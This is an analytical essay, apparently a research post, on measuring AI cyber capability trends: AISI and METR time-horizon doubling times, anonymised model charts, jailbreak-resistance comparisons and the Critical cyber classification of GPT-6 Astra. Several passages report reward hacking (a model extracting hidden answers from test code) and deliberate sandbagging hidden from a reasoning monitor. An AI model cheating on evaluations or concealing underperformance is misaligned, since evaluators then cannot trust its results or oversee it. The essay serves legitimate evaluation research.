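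Chance is a less likely explanation, though AISI hasn't published enough to exclude it. METR's 131-day estimate has a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. With the same relative error, AISI's 4.7-month estimate would have an interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months. AISI has fewer than half as many tasks as METR, so its interval is probably wider.

AISI checked whether the result depends on any one model by leaving out each in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth between 7.6-fold and 5.3-fold a year, so no single release is responsible for the estimate. The check can't detect an error that affects many of the models, such as a group of tasks that are unusually easy for newer models.

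### How long do the tasks take people?

A time horizon is only as good as the human times behind it. If experts overestimated the length of every task by the same factor, each model's time horizon would be too long by that factor and the doubling time would still be correct. An uneven error is worse. Suppose the testers' time *t′* is related to the true time *t* by

*t′* = *c* × *t*^*k*

The constant *c* only moves the line up or down, but *k* changes its slope, so the measured doubling time is the true one divided by *k*. For *k* alone to turn a true doubling time of eight months into a measured 4.7, it would have to be 1.7. Two tasks whose true lengths differ by a factor of 10 would then seem to differ by a factor of 50.

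METR has seen an effect of this size. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They think this is partly because the time estimates for SWE-bench Verified were too short for the easiest tasks. Weak models solve mainly easy tasks, so their time horizons come out too short and the rise to the newer models looks steeper.

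AISI depends on similar estimates. The Trends Report says that experts estimated the lengths of its cyber tasks, but by May 2026 AISI had timed people on over a third of them. If AISI used the same estimates for both doubling times, an error in them would shorten or lengthen both and couldn't explain the difference. If it replaced many of the estimates between the two calculations, part of the fall could come from the new times. AISI could check this by recalculating the November result with the current task lengths.

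Timing people measures a task's length only somewhat more accurately than asking experts to estimate it. When METR compared repeated attempts at the same task, 80% of single attempts were within a factor of about three of the task's estimated true length, compared with a factor of four for experts' estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that this noise inflates the 50% time horizons of models that solve the tasks with the longest recorded times, because those times are disproportionately ones that are too long by chance. A rough correction would reduce Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon by 25 to 40%, but would make little difference to those of models before Claude Opus 4.5. The same noise makes 80% time horizons too short for older and newer models alike, so AISI's February estimate, which is for 80%, should be less affected than an estimate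 for 50%.

The recorded task lengths also leave out people who failed, and on METR's longer tasks only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. If the people who gave up would have needed more time than those who finished, the recorded lengths of the hardest tasks are too short, which narrows the range of task lengths and makes the estimated doubling time too long.

Time estimates also depend on who does the tasks. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AISI acknowledges that other experts could be faster or slower than those it timed. It is therefore unwise to treat a 16-minute time horizon as 16 minutes of work for any particular professional. The choice of people does not affect the doubling time, however, if the ratio between slower and faster people's times is the same for short and long tasks.

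### When models solve the longest tasks

To measure a model's time horizon, testers need tasks that the model often fails. AISI has six cyber tasks that take eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of them on every attempt, even with AISI's cap on tokens. AISI's data therefore stop before the two models' success rates start to drop, so estimates of their time horizons depend on the assumed shape of the curve beyond that point.

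The formula shows how uncertain the result then becomes. The table gives the 80% time horizon of an invented model for two success rates on 12-hour tasks and two slopes:

| Success on 12-hour tasks | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 57 hours | 26 hours |
| 99% | 297 hours | 60 hours |

With ten attempts at each of six tasks, the difference between 95% and 99% is only two or three failures. The slope is no easier to determine, because it depends on tasks the suite doesn't contain. If a model solved every task on every attempt, the best-fitting time horizon would be infinite.

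When the longest tasks don't determine the slope of the fitted curve, the shortest ones have too much influence on it. A few careless failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, so it crosses 50% at a much longer task length. METR tested this by recalculating Claude Opus 4.6's time horizons as if it had solved every task under 15 minutes. Its results were now better, but its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% time horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

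A few tasks can have just as much effect. Without the tasks that METR has made public, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon would be 7.2 hours instead of 12, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks on which it did very well. The developer, Anthropic, told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them. The problem affects earlier models too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that the best models' time horizons were passing through in 2025.

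METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. AISI's longest tasks are shorter than METR's, and it has only six long tasks to METR's 31, so its measurements probably become unreliable before they reach 16 hours. Timing more people on long tasks would help both organisations, because METR had human times for only five of its 31 and AISI says it has "only a few" for its six.

The models AISI used for the 4.7-month estimate were much further from this limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% time horizon was 16 minutes, and at the February rate, a model released five months later would have reached about half an hour. The curve still uses results on long tasks, but the point AISI reads off it is well within the range of the data.

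The time horizon estimates for the two April 2026 models are uncertain mostly on the upper side, so AISI can be fairly confident that the models exceeded both of its earlier trends, but not about the size of the gap. It also can't calculate a new doubling time from them, because two models released in the same month don't show how fast the time horizon was rising. In its May post, AISI said it was unclear whether they represent a new trend. In July, it still counted their results among the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began.

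### METR's correction

The statistical mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 also involved the slope. METR's software was supposed to choose the curve that best matched the results, but it also penalised steep curves by subtracting β² from each curve's score, which made every curve slightly too flat. This made the 50% time horizon too long for strong models near the end of the suite and tended to make it too short for weak models, so progress looked faster than it was.

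The effect on the trend was small. A doubling time of 89 days means about 8.2 doublings in two years. Reducing the last time horizon by 20%, the largest change that METR reports for recent models, removes a third of a doubling and lengthens the doubling time to about 93 days.

Both of AISI's estimates date from before the correction, and AISI doesn't say whether its own software used the same penalty. If it did, correcting a 20% error at the end of the trend line would lengthen the doubling time from eight months to 8.8. The 80% time horizons would also grow more slowly, because the mistake reduced older models' horizons the most.

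The formula is open to question. METR tried several other curves that seemed equally reasonable, and they reduced recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% time horizons by up to 100%. A commenter on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* thinks that 80% time horizons already depend mostly on the analyst's prior assumptions. If another curve doubled the time horizon of the last model in AISI's February estimate but left the first model's unchanged, the doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to about 3.6. The simplest curve, which has one slope for all models, best predicted results on tasks METR had held back. With that curve, 50% and 80% time horizons always double at the same rate.

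### What counts as solving a task?

In June 2026, METR (2026) got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same test runs. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold.

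| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or about 19 months of progress at a doubling time of 4.2 months. Discarding the attempts left METR without any data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so that figure isn't a sensible compromise. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

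If newer models cheat more, each of these rules biases the trend. Counting cheating as success makes the trend too steep, while counting it as failure flattens it, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task without cheating. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even the standard rule doesn't guarantee comparable results.

AISI's May 2026 post on cyber time horizons doesn't mention cheating. Cheating is particularly hard to define in cybersecurity, because finding an unintended way into a system is often the skill AISI wants to measure. But a model that steals the answer from the testing software hasn't broken into the target. To make its doubling times comparable with METR's, AISI would have to publish its rule for handling cheating and the number of attempts affected.

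### Do other series agree?

AISI supports its estimate by citing METR's. The table also includes the cyber trends from Lyptus and from Peters's *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*.

| Source | Tasks | Success level | Period starts | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, February 2026 | cyber | 80% | late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus | cyber | 50% | 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
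| Peters | cyber | 50% | about 2020 | 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| METR's data, calculated by AISI | software | 80% | late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |
| METR | software | 50% | 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| METR | software | 50% | 2024 | 2.9 months | 17-fold |

All of these doubling times are under six months, so growth is fast by every estimate, but the estimates differ considerably on how fast. Small differences in doubling time compound into large differences in growth. After two years at Lyptus's rate, time horizons would be about 19 times as long, and at METR's rate since 2024 they would be about 300 times as long.

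They also disagree about how capable a given model is. With a limit of two million tokens, Lyptus put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about three hours, while METR estimated 12 hours. Peters's figure of six minutes and AISI's of over an hour differ by more than a factor of ten. Different tasks and budgets can cause such gaps without changing the slope, so the doubling times needn't be rejected, but time horizons from different sources shouldn't be compared.

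The weight the agreement deserves depends on how independent the sources are. Each uses its own human task times, so an error in AISI's task lengths would not appear in METR's series. But AISI calculated the 4.2-month figure itself and chose the same start date it had used for its own estimate. The shared start date makes the two figures easier to compare, but it also means METR's results can't count as separate support for that choice of date.

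The four sources also share a method and many models. If the logistic curve exaggerates the progress of models with nearly perfect scores, it will do so in every series. METR's tasks include some cybersecurity, and METR now runs its tests on AISI's software, Inspect, though the switch made little difference to its results on the new suite.

What developers train their models to do matters more. Tasks with a clear goal and an automatic check are easy to use for both testing and training, and nearly all the tasks in these series are of that kind. In Peters's data, all the longer tasks came from "capture the flag" competitions. If developers concentrate on such tasks, all four series could show similar doubling times that are too short for attacks on real systems. Kwa and colleagues found some evidence against this. Models did worse on METR's messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length,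 but they improved at a similar rate on both. Even the messier tasks were scored automatically, however, so the result covers only part of the difference between a test and real work.

One of the main researchers on the original paper believes that many people overstate the precision of time horizons (METR, 2026). The safest use of AISI's figures is to compare models tested on the same tasks, with the same budget and task lengths. On that basis, a doubling time of eight months for the whole period since early 2023 is compatible with one of about five months since late 2024. A planner who treats the difference as a speed-up that began in the winter of 2025 will expect further acceleration that AISI's data don't show.

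## What can outsiders check when the models are not named?

The Trends Report doesn't show which point belongs to which model, so readers can't run some of the best checks on its trend lines, such as comparing AISI's score for a model with METR's. This makes mistakes in the lines much harder to find, though it doesn't make the lines wrong.

### Why AISI leaves out the names

AISI gives only one reason, which is that it wants to illustrate broad trends and not compare models or developers. Its position suggests several others, all of them inferences:

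- AISI depends on companies' goodwill for access, and a company that expects an embarrassing chart might share less next time.
- Some points come from checkpoints that AISI tested before release, which developers may have shared in confidence.
- Readers would turn named charts into a league table, even where the differences between models are too small to mean anything. Developers would then have a reason to tune their models to AISI's tests.
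- A model's name next to a weak safeguard would tell attackers where to start.

Confidentiality before release can't fully explain why the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leaves models unnamed. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, from May 2024, calls its five models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, although the public was already using them. An AISI alignment study published on 26 November 2025, only three weeks before the Trends Report, names Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. AISI can evidently name even a pre-release model in some cases, presumably when the developer agrees.

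### What the charts give away

Most of the capability charts in the Trends Report give each model's release date. The charts for software tasks, cyber tasks and cyber time horizons also distinguish reasoning models from others, and the self-replication chart separates open from closed models as well. The biology and chemistry charts give only the date.

Readers can use the dates to guess which model is which, but major releases often come close together. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later. Both are closed reasoning models, so AISI's symbols would not distinguish them.

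Suppose a reader can date a point to within ten days either way, and that developers release, at random times, an average of two models a month that AISI might have tested. On average, 1.3 other models would come out in the same 20 days, so a reader who picked a candidate at random would be right about 55% of the time. For a line with six records, the chance of naming every model correctly would be about 3%.

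Readers are more likely to match points to models correctly if they assume that the highest point belongs to the model they consider strongest. But they can't then use the match as evidence that AISI's scores agree with other people's, because they assumed that agreement to make the match.

AISI's 2026 chart of cyber scores for named models is better for identifying the unnamed models, because a reader can look for points with the same date and a similar score. But if AISI changed the tasks, scaffold or token budget between the two charts, the scores will have changed too, and a reader can't easily tell whether two scores differ because of those changes or because they belong to different models.

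Two charts on other subjects contain more clues to the models' identities. On the safeguards chart, AISI plots each model's score on GPQA, a public benchmark, and groups the models by provider, with letters in place of the six providers' names. On the persuasion chart, it plots models by the computing power used to train them, using Epoch AI's estimates for closed models. Readers could look up both kinds of number to try to identify a model, but that wouldn't identify it on the cyber chart, because AISI doesn't use the same labels there.

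### What anonymity prevents

Outsiders can't repeat a test without knowing which model was tested. Most of AISI's tests use private tasks, so outsiders couldn't repeat those even with the names. But SWE-bench is public, so they could repeat that test if AISI named the models. If a model was open, they could download and run exactly the same version years later.

Readers also can't relate the scores to training compute or price, so they can't tell whether a rise came from more spending. A rise that came from spending ten times as much on training may stop when the money runs out, which is less of a risk for a rise at constant cost.

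Nor can they tell whether a single developer is responsible for a line. In this invented example, two developers each release three models:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 20% | 18% |
| Late 2024 | 35% | 22% |
| Mid-2025 | 60% | 27% |

The best-so-far line rises by 40 percentage points, from 20% to 60%. Without developer A's models, it would rise by only nine points. The line still correctly shows the best available model's score. But if developer A had trained its models heavily on "capture the flag" puzzles, most of the rise could reflect one company's training choices rather than progress across the industry.

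Readers also can't follow one model from chart to chart. They could easily do so in 2024, when each model had a colour label. The Green model completed less than 10% of the short computer tasks, while Purple and Blue completed 20 to 40%. Green also answered harmful questions most readily without a jailbreak, complying with up to 28% of a private set. Readers could therefore see that greater willingness to answer harmful questions didn't go with greater skill.

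The Trends Report has a "Model A" in its charts on safeguards, self-replication and persuasion, but no key showing whether these are the same model. Readers therefore can't tell how independent the trend lines are. If one unusually strong release set the latest record in cybersecurity, biology and software, the three jumps would not be separate signs of faster progress.

Labelling models with colours or codes doesn't show outsiders which versions were tested. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that it was unknown whether AISI had tested the latest versions of the five models. The same is unknown for the models in the Trends Report.

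### Are safeguards 40 times stronger?

The effect of anonymity is clearest in AISI's comparison of safeguards. To measure how strong they are, AISI records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many different harmful requests. The Trends Report gives four such comparisons:

| What AISI compared | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
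| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | over 40 |
| Two recent models from different providers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Other harmful requests and biological ones, same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| An open model and a closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

AISI put the 40-fold difference in its summary and labelled it on the chart as an increase "over 6 months". The difference between those two models is probably real. If experts were equally likely to find a jailbreak in any minute of work, a gap this large in this direction would appear between two equally resistant models in only about one in 43 comparisons. Experts also broke the older model with a publicly known weakness but had to invent a new attack for the newer one.

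A difference between two models doesn't establish a trend, even if it is real. AISI doesn't say whether the two models came from the same developer. If they did, the comparison shows that one company improved its safeguards considerably in six months. If they didn't, part of the gap may be a difference between companies, which can be tenfold even among recent models. Dividing the gap by ten would leave roughly a fourfold improvement.

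The result also depends heavily on which models AISI chose. If AISI had compared the older model with the weaker of the two providers' recent models, the time would have risen threefold, from 10 minutes to 30. With the stronger one, it would have risen 30-fold.

A large gap is easy to find among enough models, even without progress. Suppose that the expert time needed follows a log-normal distribution, that two models typically differ tenfold, and that safeguards aren't improving on average. In about one pair in ten, the newer model would still take at least 40 times as much expert time as the older one. Ten models make 45 pairs, so someone who checked them all could expect to find four or five such rises. Nothing suggests that AISI searched for its example this way, but readers can't rule it out, because AISI doesn't give the times for all the models it tested.

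Extrapolating the 40-fold rise leads to implausible forecasts. Another six months at that rate would raise the time needed to break a model from seven hours to 280. But that time depends on the attacks available as well as on the model, and in February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

AISI is open about much of this. It claims only that certain models' safeguards are improving, and it concedes that progress can seem "rapid or very muted" depending on which systems and types of misuse it measures. Its capability trend lines are better supported, since they use many models and a fixed rule for choosing the record-holders. The safeguard comparison has weaker support, but naming its models would also do the most harm, because it would tell attackers which model's safeguards were broken in ten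 minutes. AISI could have answered the main question without that risk by saying whether the two models had the same developer.

### Does a slope need names?

In defence of anonymity, one can point out that a trend line requires only dates and scores. The slope *b* of a straight line fitted through a set of points is

*b* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / Σ(*x* − *x̄*)²

where *x* is a model's release date, *y* is its score (or the logarithm of its time horizon), and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages. Deleting the names from AISI's spreadsheet would not change *b*.

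Anonymity might even improve the data. If more developers share their models because the results are anonymous, AISI can include systems it would otherwise miss. Developers also have less reason to train for AISI's tests, because a high score brings them no publicity.

Naming the models would not correct a biased trend line, but it could make the bias easier to discover. If AISI had tested its 2023 models with their safeguards on and its 2025 models with them off, the slope would be equally wrong whether or not it named them. But if the models were named, a developer, a rival or another evaluator might notice the error.

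Invented numbers show how much this should affect a reader's confidence. Suppose that one chart in five contains a serious error, and that outsiders find half of these errors when the models are named. If they find nothing wrong with a named chart, the chance that it contains a serious error falls from 20% to about 11%:

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11

For an anonymous chart in which outsiders can't find such errors, it stays at 20%.

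Naming the models helps only if outsiders then test them, and often nobody does. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different test setups may account for many of these differences, but a second measurement has a good chance of revealing a discrepancy that needs explaining.

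### The named results of 2026

AISI had named models in reports on single systems since 2024, starting with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2026 it also began naming them in comparisons over time, so readers can answer some questions that the Trends Report leaves open.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded AISI's earlier time-horizon trends, so the jump was not limited to one developer. But one model name can cover checkpoints with different capabilities. AISI reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed a cyber range called Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

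Readers can check more in the July study of open models, because UK AISI names the models and states the number of tasks, the number of attempts (five per task) and the token limit. It also reports that the open models' nearest closed equivalents stayed the same when it used the full suite of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, so the match doesn't depend on the smaller suite or the low token limit.

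With this information, a reader can see that the headline claim holds for GLM-5.2 but fails for DeepSeek V4-Pro on one test. The headline puts both models level with the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. On the simulated corporate network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best cyber models, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the best closed models on that test.

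When models are named, outsiders can also look up their prices. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, but V4-Pro was much weaker on that test. The two models did about equally well on short tasks, and those that both solved every time cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 each with V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so it may have paid different amounts.

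Readers still can't check the claim that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed, because AISI hasn't named the models or published the scores behind its earlier figure.

AISI's assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, is probably the easiest to repeat, because an outside laboratory with the model's weights and the benchmark could run the same test without AISI's help. The model came out on 16 July 2026, and its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. The two institutes used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark with 41 weaknesses in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

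### What AISI could disclose without names

Outsiders could have seen the weakness in the July headline even if AISI had called the models W, X, Y and Z, because they needed only scores, dates and labels that stay the same across tests. AISI could give each model a code and use it on every chart, as it did with the colours in 2024.

Codes would make models easier to identify, since a reader could combine a model's scores from several charts and compare them with public results. AISI could offset this by giving release dates only to the nearest quarter. In the example with two candidate models a month, a reader who knew only the quarter would guess correctly about 17% of the time instead of 55%. The rounding would hardly affect the slope over the roughly three years the charts cover.

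AISI could also do some of the checks itself and publish only the results. It has already recalculated its 4.7-month doubling time with each model left out in turn. Doing the same with each developer would show whether one company is responsible for the trend, without revealing which one.

AISI could publish other details with little added risk. In July it gave the number of cyber tasks at each difficulty level, and it could do the same for every chart. For each point, it could also state what kind of access it had to the model and when it last ran the test, which would show whether an older model could have been tested on the same tasks as newer ones.

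A cryptographic commitment would let AISI keep the names secret now and prove later that it hadn't changed them. AISI would write the names and checkpoints in a file, add a long random string, and publish a hash, which is a short code computed from the whole file. When AISI released the file years later, anyone could recompute the hash and check that it matched the published one. Without the random string, outsiders could discover the names early by hashing likely lists of models until one matched. The commitment would not prove that the scores were correct.

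Only someone who can see the confidential data can check the scores. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for how developers report tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Developers would report the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, and the number of questions and runs. When a detail is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show it to an independent third party, such as AISI, and include that party's statement in the report.

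The auditor would have to be independent of AISI, because the report is AISI's own. In 2024, AISI said it was building an external advisory panel to review its future publications, and such a panel could do the audit if developers agreed to let it see the models' names. CAISI could too, as it already tests models jointly with AISI. The auditor could compare the names, checkpoints and dates with AISI's records, recalculate the trend lines, and retest a sample of the models that are still available. For models that developers have withdrawn, it could check the scores against any transcripts AISI has kept.

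## What can a trend establish that a verdict on one model cannot, and the reverse?

A government planning its cyber defences needs to know how fast the best models are improving, whichever company makes them, so that hospitals and businesses can prepare before attackers get better tools. A developer about to release a model must judge whether that model can do something dangerous now, and decide whether to delay it, restrict access to it or add safeguards.

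Trend lines help with planning. UK AISI says it tracks the pace of cyber progress to help governments prepare, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes security advice for businesses. A pass-or-fail verdict on one model helps with the decision to release it. AISI provides evidence for such verdicts by testing models before release, when developers can still change their plans.

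### What many models add

Many imprecise measurements can together give a fairly good estimate of a rate. Suppose ten models are released at even intervals over 16 months, time horizons truly double every 4.7 months (AISI's February 2026 estimate), and each measured time horizon could be anywhere from half to twice the true one. If testers compared only two models released two months apart, the newer one would look worse more than a quarter of the time. But a line fitted through all ten would give a doubling time between 3.7 and 6.6 months in 95% of cases, so it would be clear that time horizons were rising.

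An error in one model's result has a limited effect on a fitted trend line. If testers overestimated the time horizon of a model in the middle of this series by a factor of four, the estimated doubling time would change from 4.7 months to about 4.6. The same error in the last model would shorten it to 3.6 months. Fitting a line to many models therefore protects least against an error in the newest one, which is usually the model people most want to know about. A best-so-far line offers even less protection because it relies on one result at each date.

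A trend can also give a warning while every verdict is still negative. One of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. No model completed it before April 2026, so a pass-or-fail test would have given every earlier model the same result. But *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, already completed 16 steps on average.

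Some questions can be answered only by comparing models. For example, AISI found a lag of four to seven months between open and closed models in cybersecurity. That lag is a difference between release dates, so no test of one model could have revealed it.

### Errors that all the tests share

Averaging removes only the errors that differ from one test to the next. If each test has an independent error with standard deviation σ, and all tests share an error with standard deviation τ, the error of an average over *n* tests is

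√(τ² + σ² / *n*)

With σ at 10 points and τ at 8, a single test has an error of 12.8 points. Averaging 25 tests reduces it to 8.2, and no number of tests can bring it below 8.

AISI's cyber ranges of spring 2026 shared a source of error because they had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalise models for setting off security alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. More ranges of the same kind would have made that conclusion more precise, but would not have shown whether the model could get past a security team. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends active defenders for this reason, and suggests that "capture the flag" exercises may be close to saturation.

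Many ranges also resemble each other. *RangeFactory* (2026) notes that existing tests of attacks across several computers rely on a few fixed, expert-designed scenarios. The paper describes a system that builds such ranges automatically and has produced 1,148 of them from 287 attack chains. That many scenarios would reduce the influence of any one designer's choices, but they wouldn't make up for the lack of defenders unless the new ranges included some.

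If tests misjudge every model by the same amount, the slope of the trend is still right, so a trend line can be good evidence of how fast models are improving even if it is poor evidence of how dangerous they are. The slope becomes misleading too if models improve faster against undefended systems than against defended ones. A verdict on one model has the same weakness if it is based on an undefended range. Only a different kind of test can fix this, such as AISI's defended Zero Energy range, which GPT-6.2 Astra broke into in December 2026. That result is better evidence about defended networks than any number of completed undefended ranges.

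### The frontier is not a model

The non-profit SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra's biological abilities before its release, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results. Astra set a record of 57.8% on a virology test called VCT, but its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored higher on two other tests (67.6% against 61.6%, and 66.5% against 65.9%). A chart of the highest scores would combine Astra's result on VCT with Sol's on the other two tests, although neither model achieved all three.

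Combining different models' best scores can overstate what any one model can do when a dangerous task needs several skills at once. Suppose an attack has three stages, a different model is best at each, and every model succeeds 80% of the time at its best stage and 40% at the others. Multiplying the best scores gives a 51% chance of completing the attack (0.8³), but any single model would have only a 13% chance (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4).

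But attackers can use more than one model. In its tests, RAND saw one model build on another's progress against a target, which saved time and money. The 51% figure is more relevant to a government worried about attackers with access to all three models, while 13% is the starting point for a developer deciding whether to release one of them.

A frontier line also doesn't show who can use the highest-scoring model. The cyber results in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) come from a less restricted version, which OpenAI planned to offer through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. Ordinary customers get a version that refuses more requests.

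### What success and failure prove

If a model completes an attack in a fair test, it can carry out that attack in that setting. Failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. A model with a success rate of *p* fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 26%. So after ten straight failures, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 26%. After five, the bound is 45%. Getting it below 1% would take about 300 attempts without a success.

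These bounds allow only for luck. A model can also fail because its token budget was too small, its scaffold was poor, or it refused to answer. On a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, well below the expert score of 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI's verdict was the opposite of the one the raw score would have supported.

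A model could also fail on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI found no such concealment when it told Astra about the monitor without asking it to evade detection. Still, OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that secretly tried to underperform. So a failure by a model like Astra is less reassuring than the same failure by an older one.

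AISI treated a failure properly in its first tests of Mythos Preview. The model didn't complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck on the network's ordinary office computers. Within weeks, a later checkpoint completed the range.

### Three completions in ten attempts

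The results on The Last Ones show what ten attempts can and cannot establish. The table gives exact 95% intervals, except in the last row, which gives the one-sided bound.

| Model | Completed | Plausible range of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
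| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 26% |

The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of 10 attempts and the first checkpoint did so in three of 10, but this difference could easily be luck. If the nine completions were spread at random across the 20 attempts, a split at least this uneven would occur 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The later checkpoint would have needed nine completions for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the true completion rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need between 40 and 50 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. UK AISI describes the later checkpoint's cyber results as stronger. The first completion of Cooling Tower supports this, but the counts on The Last Ones add little evidence.

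The first completion in April was more informative because it showed that the model could take over a small, undefended corporate network from start to finish, which no model had done before in AISI's tests. That verdict would change little even if the true success rate were 7%, the low end of the interval. An attacker who could try 20 times at no risk would still have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once.

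Mythos Preview had three completions and Opus 4.6 had none, but that difference could be chance, since two equally good models would produce a split that uneven 21% of the time. AISI had also run five other models with the same budget of 100 million tokens, and those five and Opus 4.6 had no completions in a combined 40 attempts. If all seven models were equally good, the chance of all three completions falling to Mythos Preview would be only about 0.6%. AISI therefore needed results from several other models before its verdict on Mythos Preview could support a convincing comparison with its predecessors.

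Most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 in average steps came from its three complete runs. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, six more than Opus 4.6, but the complete runs contributed 96 of its roughly 220 steps. Its other seven runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16.

### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets levels of dangerous capability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find zero-days (previously unknown flaws) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

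On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that preliminary test results were strong enough that the company couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Pausing before a firm verdict makes sense when a model's failures on tests prove little and waiting could be dangerous. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it published most of the evidence in the system card.

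Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, but OpenAI had reason to distrust the result because in one task the model couldn't exploit the flaw it was given and used a different published flaw it recalled. OpenAI then built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and used two zero-days. In another internal test of 22 targets, nearly all of them vulnerable only through zero-days, Astra broke into ten and Sol into one.

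The most direct evidence came from long tests on real software. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies that work on parts of a task). Human experts could supervise it for safety but not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a test on an operating system, Astra needed no more than 12 hours to find a way to go from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI's announcement says this attack combined several flaws, whereas the system card says one was enough, but either would count as a success.

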